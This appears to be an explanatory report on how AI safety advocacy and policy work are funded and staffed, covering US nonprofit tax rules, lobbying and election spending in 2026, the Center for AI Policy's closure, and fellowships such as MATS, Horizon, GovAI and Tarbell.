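A 501(c)(3), named after a section of the US tax code, is a charity such as FAR.AI, and donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025) explains that a charity may do only a limited amount of lobbying and may not campaign in elections. A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, can campaign as long as that isn't its main activity. It can also lobby full-time, according to the Internal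 Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, but people who give to an AI advocacy group of this type normally can't deduct their gifts.

A charity that loses its status by lobbying too much can't become a 501(c)(4) afterwards, so its directors have good reason to stay well inside the limit. Most charities can choose a sliding scale based on what they spend on their charitable purposes, which the IRS sets out in *Measuring lobbying activity*:

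| Part of the charity's yearly spending | Share it may spend on lobbying |
|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% |
| Next $500,000 | 15% |
| Next $500,000 | 10% |
| Anything above $1.5 million | 5%, until the total reaches $1 million |

A charity that spends $1.5 million a year can therefore put $100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 = $225,000 into lobbying, or 15% of its budget. The allowance reaches its ceiling of $1 million at a budget of $17 million, or about 6% of the budget. A charity that exceeds its limit by $40,000 in one year owes $10,000 in tax, and one that lobbies excessively over four years can lose its exemption.

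The legal meaning of lobbying is also narrower than the everyday one. In a letter answering questions about foundations, the IRS (2004) wrote that lobbying covers only attempts to influence a legislative body, so the limits on lobbying don't apply to talking to executive officials about a regulation. This matters for AI because executive officials made some of the most important US decisions of 2026, such as the Commerce Department's order to suspend Claude Fable 5.

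### What foundations and donor-advised funds may pay for

Private foundations can fund groups that lobby, though people in AI safety often say they can't. Alliance for Justice, which advises nonprofits on advocacy law, lists this belief as a misconception in *What to Know About Advocacy Grants*. A foundation can't lobby, and it faces a prohibitive tax if it earmarks a grant for lobbying. Earmarking requires an oral or written agreement that the recipient will use the money that way. But a foundation can give general support to a charity that lobbies, and the charity can decide to spend some of it on lobbying. In an example from the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a charity tells a foundation that it lobbies its state legislature on mental health laws. The foundation owes no tax even if the charity later spends the grant on that lobbying.

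Foundations can also pay for projects that include some lobbying. Suppose a charity plans a $500,000 project on AI audits and budgets $100,000 of it for lobbying Congress. Under the IRS's *Specific project grants*, one foundation could give up to $400,000, the part that isn't lobbying. A second foundation could give the other $100,000, because each has to compare only its own grants with the non-lobbying budget. Together they would fund the whole project, and neither would owe tax.

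The rules are much tighter for grants to a 501(c)(4). A foundation must investigate the group beforehand, sign a written agreement, collect reports on the spending, and forbid lobbying with the money, so it could pay for the group's research but not for its lobbyist. Community foundations, which count as public charities, can pay for lobbying directly within their own limits.

A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity that owns the money but takes the donor's advice on where to give it. The U.S. Code (2014) taxes payments from such a fund to individuals. It also taxes payments to most groups that aren't charities, unless the purpose is charitable and the sponsoring charity supervises the spending as a foundation would. Some donors treat these accounts as closed to political groups. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* has a separate list of advocacy groups that the writer couldn't support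 from their donor-advised fund, which holds most of their charitable money. These funds can still pay charities that lobby, and *Are Donor-Advised Funds Facilitating Opaque Giving to Politically Engaged Charities?* (2025) found that they do.

The tax rules therefore mostly hurt groups that want to lobby without limit. They don't explain why advocacy charities are also short of money. A commenter on the 2026 appeal to donors named several charities that can take foundation money, including Palisade Research and PauseAI US, and thought nearly all of them needed more. The commenter thought big funders didn't like advocacy about extreme AI risks.

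### What the deduction is worth

The 2026 appeal included a calculation for a donor who earns $5 million a year and is choosing between a charity and a 501(c)(4). Two new rules affect the result. Kraschel and York (2025), in *Changes to Charitable Giving Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, explain that from 2026 donors can't deduct gifts up to 0.5% of their income, and that people in the top tax bracket save at most 35 cents for each dollar they deduct. A $1 million gift to a charity then works out like this:

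1. The first 0.5% of income, $25,000, earns no deduction.
2. The donor deducts the remaining $975,000.
3. At 35 cents in the dollar, this saves $341,250 in tax.
4. The gift costs the donor $658,750.

For the same after-tax cost, the donor could give a 501(c)(4) only $658,750, about a third less. Advocacy would have to do roughly 52% more good per dollar to be the better choice. The appeal's author thinks it easily does, because so few other donors pay for it. That is a judgement about the groups, which the tax calculation can neither support nor refute.

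The gap in cost between giving to the two kinds of group depends on the donor. A $15,000 gift from someone who earns $3 million falls entirely below the 0.5% floor, so it costs the same whichever kind of group receives it. State income taxes can widen the gap for large gifts. Giving shares that have risen in value can also widen it, because a donor who gives them to a charity avoids capital gains tax as well. Such gifts are common among AI company staff.

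### Counting researchers and advocates

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, tried to measure the imbalance between research and advocacy by counting people instead of money. In 2025 he counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on AI governance in the United States, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

He went through organisations' websites and LinkedIn and sorted people by job title. "Fellow" and "policy analyst" counted as research, while "government relations associate" and "communications director" counted as advocacy. He divided managers and support staff between the two according to what their organisations did. He left out government employees, most professors, technical alignment researchers and fieldbuilders. He often decided whether someone worked on AI governance from a quick look at their biography.

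Green-Lowe didn't publish the list, because some of these organisations prefer not to draw attention to their work on catastrophic risks. He offered to show it privately to people he trusted not to pass it on. He had a clear interest in the result, because his advocacy group was running out of money and the count was part of a series of posts urging donors to shift from research to advocacy.

But some of his choices worked against his argument. He left out Epoch AI's 22 staff, and counting them as researchers would have raised the ratio to 4.0. He also left out his own ten employees, on the grounds that they would soon be looking for other jobs, but counting all of them as advocates would have lowered the ratio to 3.1.

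Counting staff by job title is a bigger problem than either omission, since an analyst may also brief legislators' staff. Green-Lowe allowed for this by assuming that researchers spend 10% of their time on advocacy and do it half as well as professionals, which still leaves nearly three researchers per advocate. If they spent 30% of their time on it and did it as well as professionals, the ratio would fall to about 1.2. Nobody seems to have asked the researchers how they spend their time, and their answers could change the ratio more than any other correction.

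Green-Lowe thinks the ratio should be reversed. He compares governance researchers to surveyors on a building site. A surveyor is worth hiring for a crew of a thousand, but if there are only two workers, both should be putting up walls. The comparison works for research whose only use is to help people lobby Congress, but less well for a study that also helps a company write its safety rules or a British official design a test, since they can use the study without an American lobbyist.

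### How much money goes to advocacy

The best available estimate is that about 2.5% of AI safety funding goes to direct advocacy, meaning the kind of lobbying that a 501(c)(4) can do freely. The estimate came from an unnamed person who knew the funding world and was cited in a former staff member's account of the Center for AI Policy's closure. The former staff member found less than 2% in public grant lists, but expected the true share to be higher because funders don't publish every grant and may be especially quiet about political ones. The former staff member was 90% confident that the true share was between 1% and 15%.

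If total spending is $800 million a year, the writer's best guess, direct advocacy would get $20 million at 2.5%, but anywhere from $8 million to $120 million across the full range. The total is also uncertain, ranging from $400 million to $2 billion. The share also depends on how advocacy is defined, and the unnamed source thought advocacy in a broader sense probably received 5% to 15%.

The estimate is good enough to show that lobbying was a small part of the field's spending in 2025, but not that the share was too small, because a few experienced people can lobby much of Congress. The Center for AI Policy had two lobbyists for all 535 members.

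### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

The Center for AI Policy started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. Most of them left soon after the center made its first professional hires that winter. Raising money was easy at first: in 2024, several donors promised six-figure sums after a half-hour video call, and Green-Lowe found it harder to recruit staff than to fund their salaries. The staff reached ten in January 2025.

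Green-Lowe asked Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic and several other funders for support in 2025, but none of them gave any. In May the group had about $150,000 left and was spending $133,000 a month. It closed later that year.

A former staff member blames both the group's own mistakes and the high bar that funders set. The group hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about strategy, and two early members left. One departing employee had come to doubt that Congress would pass significant legislation in the next few years.

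Funders wanted advocacy groups to have outstanding leaders, and staff with long experience in Congress or AI safety. The former staff member counted four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts on the major funders' staffs, and suspected that grantmakers favoured the kind of work they knew. Funders also like quick, visible results, which the group couldn't easily provide. Three congressional offices accepted its edits to draft bills, but it couldn't name them without breaking Washington's rules of discretion, and none of the bills passed. The former staff member admits nobody really knows how much the group achieved.

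Funders did support advocacy groups. Open Philanthropy gave $3 million in August 2024 to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a 501(c)(4) that lobbies Congress on AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the Center for AI Policy more than once. These grants are evidence against a general ban on advocacy, but they are consistent with a high standard that a group with a more experienced team could meet.

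One commenter on the group's last public appeal advised caution, because funders who had all said no might know something they wouldn't publish. That is sensible advice for a small donor, but the refusals weren't independent. Green-Lowe says some funders turned the group down after third parties told them it wasn't worth supporting, so a few people's low opinions could have reached several funders.

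Tax status made fundraising even harder for the group. A private donor had pledged money to a sister charity that the group was setting up, but the IRS hadn't yet approved the charity. Manifund, itself a charity, could send only a limited amount to a 501(c)(4). It promised at least $50,000, but the group needed $1.6 million a year.

Both explanations are probably right. A young organisation that hires badly can often recover if a donor funds it for another year, and a high bar makes that extra funding less likely. To know whether funders treat advocacy unfairly, someone would have to compare the Center with research groups that had similar staff problems and see how many got their grants renewed. Nobody has published such a comparison.

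### Why funders are cautious about advocacy

Some of the caution applies to advocacy in general, because weak advocacy can do lasting damage, while a weak research paper usually wastes only the money spent on it. Congress seldom repeals a law completely, so a badly designed rule for AI companies could stay in force for decades. Advocates could also turn AI safety into one party's cause, as happened with climate change. A clumsy first meeting may leave a legislator's staff unwilling to hear from the next group.

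The former staff member replies that AI was going to become a political issue with or without safety groups. The Center deliberately worked with offices from both parties. Legislators can also add an expiry date to a law, which would limit the damage from a bad one. As for wasted meetings, the writer thinks a good event leaves a politician more interested in the subject, so one group's meeting may help the next group get one.

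Green-Lowe replied that the benefits were too large to wait for certainty. He estimated that his group's proposed audit law would cost about $60 million a year for the government and $1 billion for the industry. He compared this with a 0.1% chance of avoiding a billion deaths. At $1 million per life, a value he considered conservative, that chance is worth $1 trillion.

The calculation assumes that the law could only reduce the danger. Cautious funders worry that a bad law might increase it, for example by giving countries with weaker rules an advantage. If a law had a 0.1% chance of preventing the disaster and an equal chance of causing it, the expected benefit would be zero, however many lives were at stake. Green-Lowe answered some of these fears separately. He thought that AI companies' threats to move abroad weren't credible, and that stricter security requirements would slow the flow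 of American technology to China. A funder who accepts those answers has much less reason to withhold money.

He also objected to waiting for more research. AI is changing faster each year, so in his view a law would be no easier to write later. His draft included an office whose only job was to keep the law's technical thresholds up to date. These points are a strong reply to anyone who wants to wait until the technology stabilizes, but they don't answer a funder who thinks the advocates themselves aren't ready.

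### What companies spend on lobbying

The 2026 appeal contrasted more than $100 million of lobbying by the AI industry in 2025 with the $310,000 spent by the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, the most by any AI safety group of its type. But the larger figure covers far more than AI companies, because it counts what lobbying firms earned from AI-related issues for any client. More than 500 organisations lobbied on AI in the first half of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). In 2023, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023), such organisations included Coca-Cola, several sports leagues, the recording industry, and a group for older Americans that was worried about age discrimination by hiring software. Some of them wanted more rules for AI.

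The companies' own lobbying filings allow a cleaner comparison. Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). They spent another $2.11 million and $1.53 million from July to September, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Together they spent about $9.4 million in nine months, roughly 30 times what the Action Fund spent in all of 2025. That ratio is a tenth of the one in the appeal.

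Company lobbying has also grown quickly. OpenAI spent $380,000 in 2023. Anthropic registered to lobby for the first time that year and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter. Its spending in the same quarter of 2026 was up to 42 times as high. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, spent $640,000 in all of 2024 and $2.15 million in the third quarter of 2026.

The filings list subjects but seldom show which side a company took. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026) reports that Anthropic lobbied on chip export controls and on AI provisions in a child safety bill, while OpenAI lobbied on safety oversight and the testing of its models' hacking abilities. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Anthropic spent more than OpenAI and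 supports stricter rules, which is hard to reconcile with his claim, but it may still lobby against particular rules that would hurt it. Green-Lowe recalled that Anthropic had mostly opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill, in 2024.

### Election money in 2026

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. In 2025, a group of investors and AI executives started one called Leading the Future to support candidates who want light national regulation instead of separate state laws. It had raised over $100 million by that November, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025). Its main donors were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Meta planned to spend another $65 million on state races, according to *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*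 (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

Supporters of stricter rules set up a rival network, Public First, and Anthropic pledged it $20 million in February 2026. By September its main group, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports how much the two networks said they had spent by the November elections and how their candidates did.

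| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | One light national law | Stricter oversight |
| Spending on the 2026 midterms | At least $54m | More than $63m |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on the Alex Bores primary | $8m against | $15m in support |

Public First therefore spent more than its main opponent, which readers of the lobbying figures would not have expected. The win rates are a poor measure of which network had more influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway, while Public First took part in harder races. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote sweeping AI laws in California and Colorado.

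Spending more didn't always help. Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law, lost his primary in June even though Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent against him. Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate who lost in South Carolina, a strongly Republican state. It also spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose.

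The Bores race also gives funders some reason to fear a backlash, though in that race the backlash hit Bores's opponents. The campaign against Bores mobilised AI safety supporters, and many OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's part in it. Brockman then dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. A safety group that attacked a popular politician could provoke the same reaction.

Much of the new money on the safety side comes from Anthropic, and the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that millions more came from donors whose names aren't public. Anthropic says its $40 million isn't for supporting or opposing candidates. But the network spent $63 million on the midterms, and Public First Action had raised only $40 million from other donors by September. It may have raised much more in the autumn, or spent some of the $63 million on ads about issues rather than candidates.

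If election spending counts as advocacy, the 2025 estimate of advocacy's share is out of date. Public First spent about three times as much on one election as the former staff member thought the whole field spent on direct advocacy in a year. Adding the $80 million to the $1.85 billion expected from the field's funders in 2026 would put advocacy at 4% or more of the total. Half the money came from a company, so the increase doesn't show that philanthropic funders have changed their minds.

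Election money can help elect a sympathetic legislator, but someone still has to write the bill and explain it to other legislators' offices. Opponents have an easier task because they only need to stop a bill in one chamber. After the election, a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. When the Center for AI Policy closed, its former staff member knew of no other advocacy group still drafting a comprehensive AI safety law.

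## Training programmes, hiring and professional networks

Short paid fellowships have become a common way into both drafting AI bills and testing AI models. Fellows get some training and meet people who may later hire them.

### From a course to a research job

A newcomer to technical research might take an introductory course, such as one of BlueDot Impact's, and then apply to MATS for about twelve weeks of research under a mentor. For summer 2026, MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 2,210 completed applications, two and a half times as many as three cohorts earlier. A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short, and a second round of automated scoring reduced the pool to roughly 600, who then applied to particular mentors. MATS made about 120 offers, or about one for every eighteen applicants.

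Fellows that summer received $15,000 and a $12,000 computing budget, plus housing and meals, according to MATS. For winter 2027, MATS offers $19,200 and doubles the computing budget to $24,000, which is 24 times the credits Anthropic usually gives an outside researcher. Strong fellows can apply for another six to twelve months of funding, which gives them more time to finish a paper. These extensions are much easier to get than a place in the programme, with an acceptance rate of roughly 80% according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*.

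MATS reports that 75% of the people who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Alumni have joined Anthropic and MIRI, and some founded Apollo Research. But the first months after the programme can be unsettled. MATS found that 61% of the 36 fellows in a 2024 extension were working full-time on AI safety within five months. A third of the group were doing independent research, and only 6% had jobs at technical safety organisations. Another 22% were studying for a doctorate, and 17% still had no job that December. The field has far more money now, so later cohorts may have found work faster.

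### From a fellowship to a government office

The closest equivalent in American policy is the Horizon Fellowship. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that started in 2022, pays technology experts to work in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) sets out the steps for the 2027 cohort:

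1. From January to March, fellows train part-time and online in how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. The training ends with a weekend in Washington, where they meet dozens of policy experts.
2. In April and May, they apply to the offices they want to join. Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Nearly all of them find a place, and most get several offers.
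3. They usually start work in the summer. Horizon pays the salary and the host office directs the work.

Most fellows stay for a year and may renew for a second term. Junior fellows stay for six months and can work only at think tanks. The notice doesn't give the number of applicants, so it's unclear whether Horizon is more selective than MATS. Horizon is certainly smaller, with 27 fellows in its 2025 cohort, its largest at the time, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

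People who prefer policy research can apply for three-month fellowships at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London and Washington. GovAI pairs each research fellow with a supervisor from its staff or wider network, according to its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*. The 2026 stipend in Washington is $21,000, according to *GovAI DC Summer Fellowship 2026 ($21,000 stipend)* (Ogar, 2026). Opportunity Desk (2026) also reports stipend information for 2026.

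| Programme | Length | Pay | Pay per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000, plus housing and meals | $1,250 |
| GovAI London, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | £12,000 | £1,000 |
| GovAI Washington, summer 2026 | 3 months | $21,000 | About $1,600 |
| Horizon junior fellow, 2027 | 6 months | $78,000 a year | $1,500 |
| Horizon fellow, 2027 | 12 months | $130,000 a year | $2,500 |

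Horizon also gives each fellow $17,000 in place of benefits, and it pays senior fellows at least $190,000. Policy trainees therefore receive about as much as technical ones, even counting MATS's free housing. Technical fellows can earn more later if they move to a company.

Over 90% of Horizon's alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government. MATS's figure of 75% is not directly comparable because it counts only jobs in MATS's own field, while Horizon's includes alumni who now work on biotechnology. Neither figure measures how many of these people would have found similar work without a fellowship.

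### How many people each field employs

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. They worked at 67 technical organisations and 49 non-technical ones. McAleese estimated the number at each organisation by looking at its staff page, LinkedIn and published work, and then making what he called an intuitive guess.

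One reader noticed that McAleese's list included Apart Research twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other. Another thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, against McAleese's 30. McAleese agreed that he could be undercounting DeepMind and Anthropic, and his method also misses employees who spend only some of their time on safety. A third reader pointed out that his estimates for past years kept rising, and suggested that the true current technical total might be 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 people. But some of the rise came from a change in the model, which now uses each organisation's present size for every year of its existence. That change doesn't affect the 2025 figure.

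McAleese estimated that there were 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff in 2022. By his estimates, the number of non-technical staff grew fivefold in three years while the number of technical staff doubled, although he also found more organisations the second time. The non-technical count probably also misses some people, such as a Horizon fellow hired by a Senate committee, who works on AI policy but not for an AI safety organisation.

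### Why references matter so much

The number of MATS fellows in one summer equals a fifth of the technical staff McAleese counted, and junior researchers need supervisors. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that senior people with time to supervise were scarce. Organisations therefore look for recruits who can work mostly on their own, which is hard to judge from a CV or an interview. They rely most on having worked with the person, or on a recommendation from a trusted colleague who has. Ordinary academic references don't help much, since "every professor says their students are brilliant".

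Mentoring lets employers judge a researcher's ability with little extra effort. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists Anthropic's alignment team, Redwood Research and Britain's AI Security Institute among the groups that supervise fellows. Each can watch someone work for twelve weeks before discussing a job. This helps both the fellow and the employer, but an equally able researcher without such a mentor has a harder time proving their ability.

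Alumni think they gain both skills and contacts. In a 2025 MATS survey with 123 respondents, 32 said the programme improved their research or technical skill, 30 said it strengthened their CV, 24 said it gave them professional connections, and 21 said it gave them a mentor's reference. People who did well were probably more likely to respond.

Mentors at MATS were more likely to choose applicants who had a reference from an AI safety organisation. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* tests whether references also predict performance in the programme, using mentors' ratings of 86 fellows. The 32 fellows with a reference from a safety organisation had an average rating of 7.65, against 7.31 for the rest. Those with a reference from an academic in AI averaged 7.18, against 7.67 for those without one. But where MATS also had reviewers' scores of the original applications, adding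 the safety reference to those scores did not improve the prediction of mentors' ratings.

That suggests a contact in the field does more to help an applicant get in than to indicate their ability. The evidence is weak, though, because the sample is small and includes only people MATS accepted. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants without contacts would have done.

People make many of these contacts by sharing an office. GovAI gives its London fellows a desk and lunch on weekdays. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, runs a similar programme, and its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* reports that fellows in Washington call the relationships they build there one of the most valuable parts of the fellowship. Some of GovAI's fellows do practical projects instead of research. According to GovAI's *UK Summer Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, Coefficient Giving and the AI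 Security Institute have both proposed such projects. A newcomer can therefore make an impression on Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, within three months.

Some policy jobs are also never advertised. Horizon's Career Accelerator, a nine-month online programme, tells participants about such openings and introduces them to hiring managers, according to La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). People outside such programmes could miss these jobs and wrongly conclude that nobody is hiring.

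### Few ways into advocacy

Unadvertised openings might partly explain why the British lobbyist had trouble finding a job, but advocacy does seem to have very few entry-level positions. The former staff member of the Center for AI Policy wrote that most AI safety advocates have at least ten years' experience. Small groups have little room for trainees, and a beginner who annoyed a legislator's staff could damage a relationship that the group had spent months building.

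Horizon's programmes help people into policy work but have avoided advocacy. Its Career Accelerator can pay participants up to $100,000, for example to cover an unpaid internship in Congress. In 2025, when the limit was $50,000, Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Horizon Career Accelerator Funding Request* ruled out work at 501(c)(4) groups and any other lobbying or campaigning. A participant could get money to help a senator write an AI bill, but not to work for a group lobbying that senator. Horizon has some reason to be careful, because tax law limits how much lobbying a charity can do.

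Horizon may still be training future advocates, because people who have worked in Congress often become lobbyists later. Teichman's interviewees said that government experience was what candidates for governance jobs most often lacked. Many strong technical candidates didn't know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch, and reading alone doesn't teach someone how to build trust across parties. Teichman did fewer interviews about governance than about technical work, so this finding is tentative. If it is right, a year in a congressional office is better preparation for advocacy than a three-month research project.

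### Moves from universities and government to companies

Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the centre of AI research has moved from universities to private laboratories, which have the data, computing power and engineers. They mention the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which two DeepMind researchers shared with a university scientist. They are writing about AI research in general, and people who work on AI risk may or may not be following the same path.

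The share of MATS applicants at doctoral level rose from 20% to 28% over four cohorts, which suggests that more highly trained researchers were looking for a way into the field. The recorded share fell to 8% in summer 2026, but the figures for that cohort add up to only 75%, so the fall may be partly due to missing data. Some fellows also move from MATS to universities, at least for a few years. After the 2024 extension, 22% of fellows were doing doctorates.

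The evidence about government safety institutes is even thinner. Berger's remark that they have a hard time keeping staff is an informed impression, without a count of who left or where they went. Companies could plausibly recruit from the AI Security Institute, because its researchers mentor at MATS alongside people from Anthropic and OpenAI, who know their work and whose employers can offer shares. But without yearly figures for departures and destinations, outsiders can't tell whether staff are leaving steadily or only a few well-known people have left.

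### Horizon's fellows in Congress

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) described a substantial policy network, in contrast to the complaint that such networks are thin. It reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen Horizon fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI developers.

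Critics worried about the fellows' influence on the agenda. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of human extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought a licensing system would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, said congressional fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Muehlhauser sat on its board. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Jason Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board. Matheny ran RAND, a think tank that hosted Horizon fellows, and belonged to the trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

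Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, replied that the fellowship doesn't pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or steer fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. The House Science Committee and one of the three senators' offices said their own staff supervised their fellows. One fellow, at the Senate Commerce Committee, had worked mostly on a law about semiconductors and science funding. Open Philanthropy also argued that licensing would burden rich companies most, because smaller developers build less dangerous systems and wouldn't need a licence.

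The reply about screening is hard to accept in full. Open Philanthropy wrote in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also wrote there that it valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview, so the shared interest was more of a preference than a test. Horizon's later web page left the passage out.

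Zwetsloot also didn't answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. The answer is partly available in tax filings. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024, of which $11.8 million, or 39%, came from Good Ventures. The next two largest sources both run donor-advised funds, so some of their money could also have come from the fortune behind Good Ventures.

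Fortune (2023) called the influence covert, but Politico found many of the placements on Horizon's own website, although it was harder to see who paid for them. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Horizon could provide this without weakening its defence. Other organisations, such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for fellows in Congress, and people on both sides of the dispute blamed Congress's shortage of technical staff.

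### Whether policy networks are thin

A small network can be well connected. In 2023, within about a year of starting, Horizon had people in several of the offices that mattered most for AI law. MATS has many more alumni (446 by early 2026, compared with a little over 100 current and former Horizon fellows), but a researcher who wants to influence a bill would probably learn more from Horizon's network.

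Funding explains the difference in size better than age does. Horizon and MATS started at around the same time, and GovAI published its first research agenda in 2018. According to the 2026 appeal to donors, Coefficient Giving's funding for MATS in 2025 was nearly $40 million, more than the grants to Horizon that Grantable lists for three years in total. Some of that money trains policy people, since policy and governance is one of MATS's seven tracks. Horizon also spends much more on each person, because it pays most fellows for at least a year.

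Policy networks are also easy to overlook because advising and introductions leave little public trace, whereas MATS can cite more than 215 publications. Horizon Institute for Public Service says it has supported more than 1,000 people through events, advising and headhunting, and that this has led to dozens of job moves. Its Career Accelerator had 45 participants in its second cohort, and Horizon hopes to serve 100 to 150 a year, according to its *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*. A count of full-time fellows alone would leave out most of these people.

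Where someone may legally work matters more in policy. MATS covers the cost of an American exchange visa for fellows who need one. The Accelerator can't sponsor visas and generally expects participants to already have the right to work in the United States. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy can't provide American or British visas either, but it accepts remote fellows from many countries. GovAI can sponsor a three-month visa for London, but a foreigner who spends the summer there writing about American AI law doesn't get to know the congressional staff who might later hire them.

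## Journalism on AI risk and its funders

Some people enter AI risk work through a paid placement at a newspaper or magazine, but the newsrooms that host them are often short of money. Journalism has serious trouble earning money from the good it does, because the people it helps most may never read it. In 2020 the newsletter Popular Information reported that Darden Restaurants, which owns Olive Garden, gave no paid sick leave unless the law required it. Ten hours later the company announced paid sick leave for all its staff. Judd Legum, the newsletter's founder, credits its reporting with helping to win sick leave for 170,000 restaurant workers. The workers didn't have to subscribe to benefit, and only a small percentage of the newsletter's 540,000 readers pay.

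### What an investigation costs

A reporter can write up a new chatbot in an afternoon, but an investigation of the company behind it may take months and still find nothing worth printing. It can also need fact-checkers, lawyers, travel and security, and Mother Jones' *Deepen Your Investment With a Major Gift* asks donors to pay for all of these. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a charity, pays journalists an average of more than $7,600 for each article it supports, according to The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile account that treats the sum as lavish. A newsletter charging $36 a year, the discounted price of Popular Information, would need 212 new subscribers to cover one such article.

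AI is also hard to learn. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, said that Tarbell's reporters had read the relevant paper before calling him and made far fewer factual errors than most journalists he had dealt with. He was recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell at the time, so he wasn't a neutral judge. The Tarbell Center argues in a fundraising appeal that even well-informed technology desks prioritize model releases and funding deals.

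Advertising can't easily fill the gap, because publishers are losing visitors. Visits from search engines fell by a third in 2025, and publishers expect them to fall another 43% within three years, according to AI News Dashboard's summary of a Reuters Institute survey of 280 news executives.

Readers do pay for some AI reporting. Understanding AI's *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom* told the newsletter's subscribers that their money now paid the salary of Kai Williams, a reporter whom Tarbell had supported until then. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wasn't sure in late 2025 that the subject needed more investment, since he never had trouble finding articles about technology. But there can be many articles and still few investigations. A common complaint at the Reuters Institute's 2026 conference was that AI coverage often lacks expert sources and repeats the companies' own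 accounts.

### Tarbell's fellowships and grants

Cillian Crosson founded Tarbell in 2022, and it now has a staff of 12. Its main programme is a year-long fellowship. According to Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*, Tarbell gives applicants a work test and an interview before any newsroom interviews them. Fellows study AI and journalism full-time over the summer, then spend nine months as reporters at a host newsroom, with the possibility of another year. Tarbell pays most of them $75,000 to $120,000. Hosts have included Time, Bloomberg, The Guardian, NBC News and The Verge.

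Tarbell's fellowship grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, and Tarbell announced 21 more in September 2026. By late 2025, 42% of full-time alumni had found journalism jobs at leading outlets. MATS and Horizon report much higher success rates, but Tarbell's figure leaves out freelancers and people whose extra year Tarbell was funding. Newsrooms were also cutting staff. NBC News took on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs.

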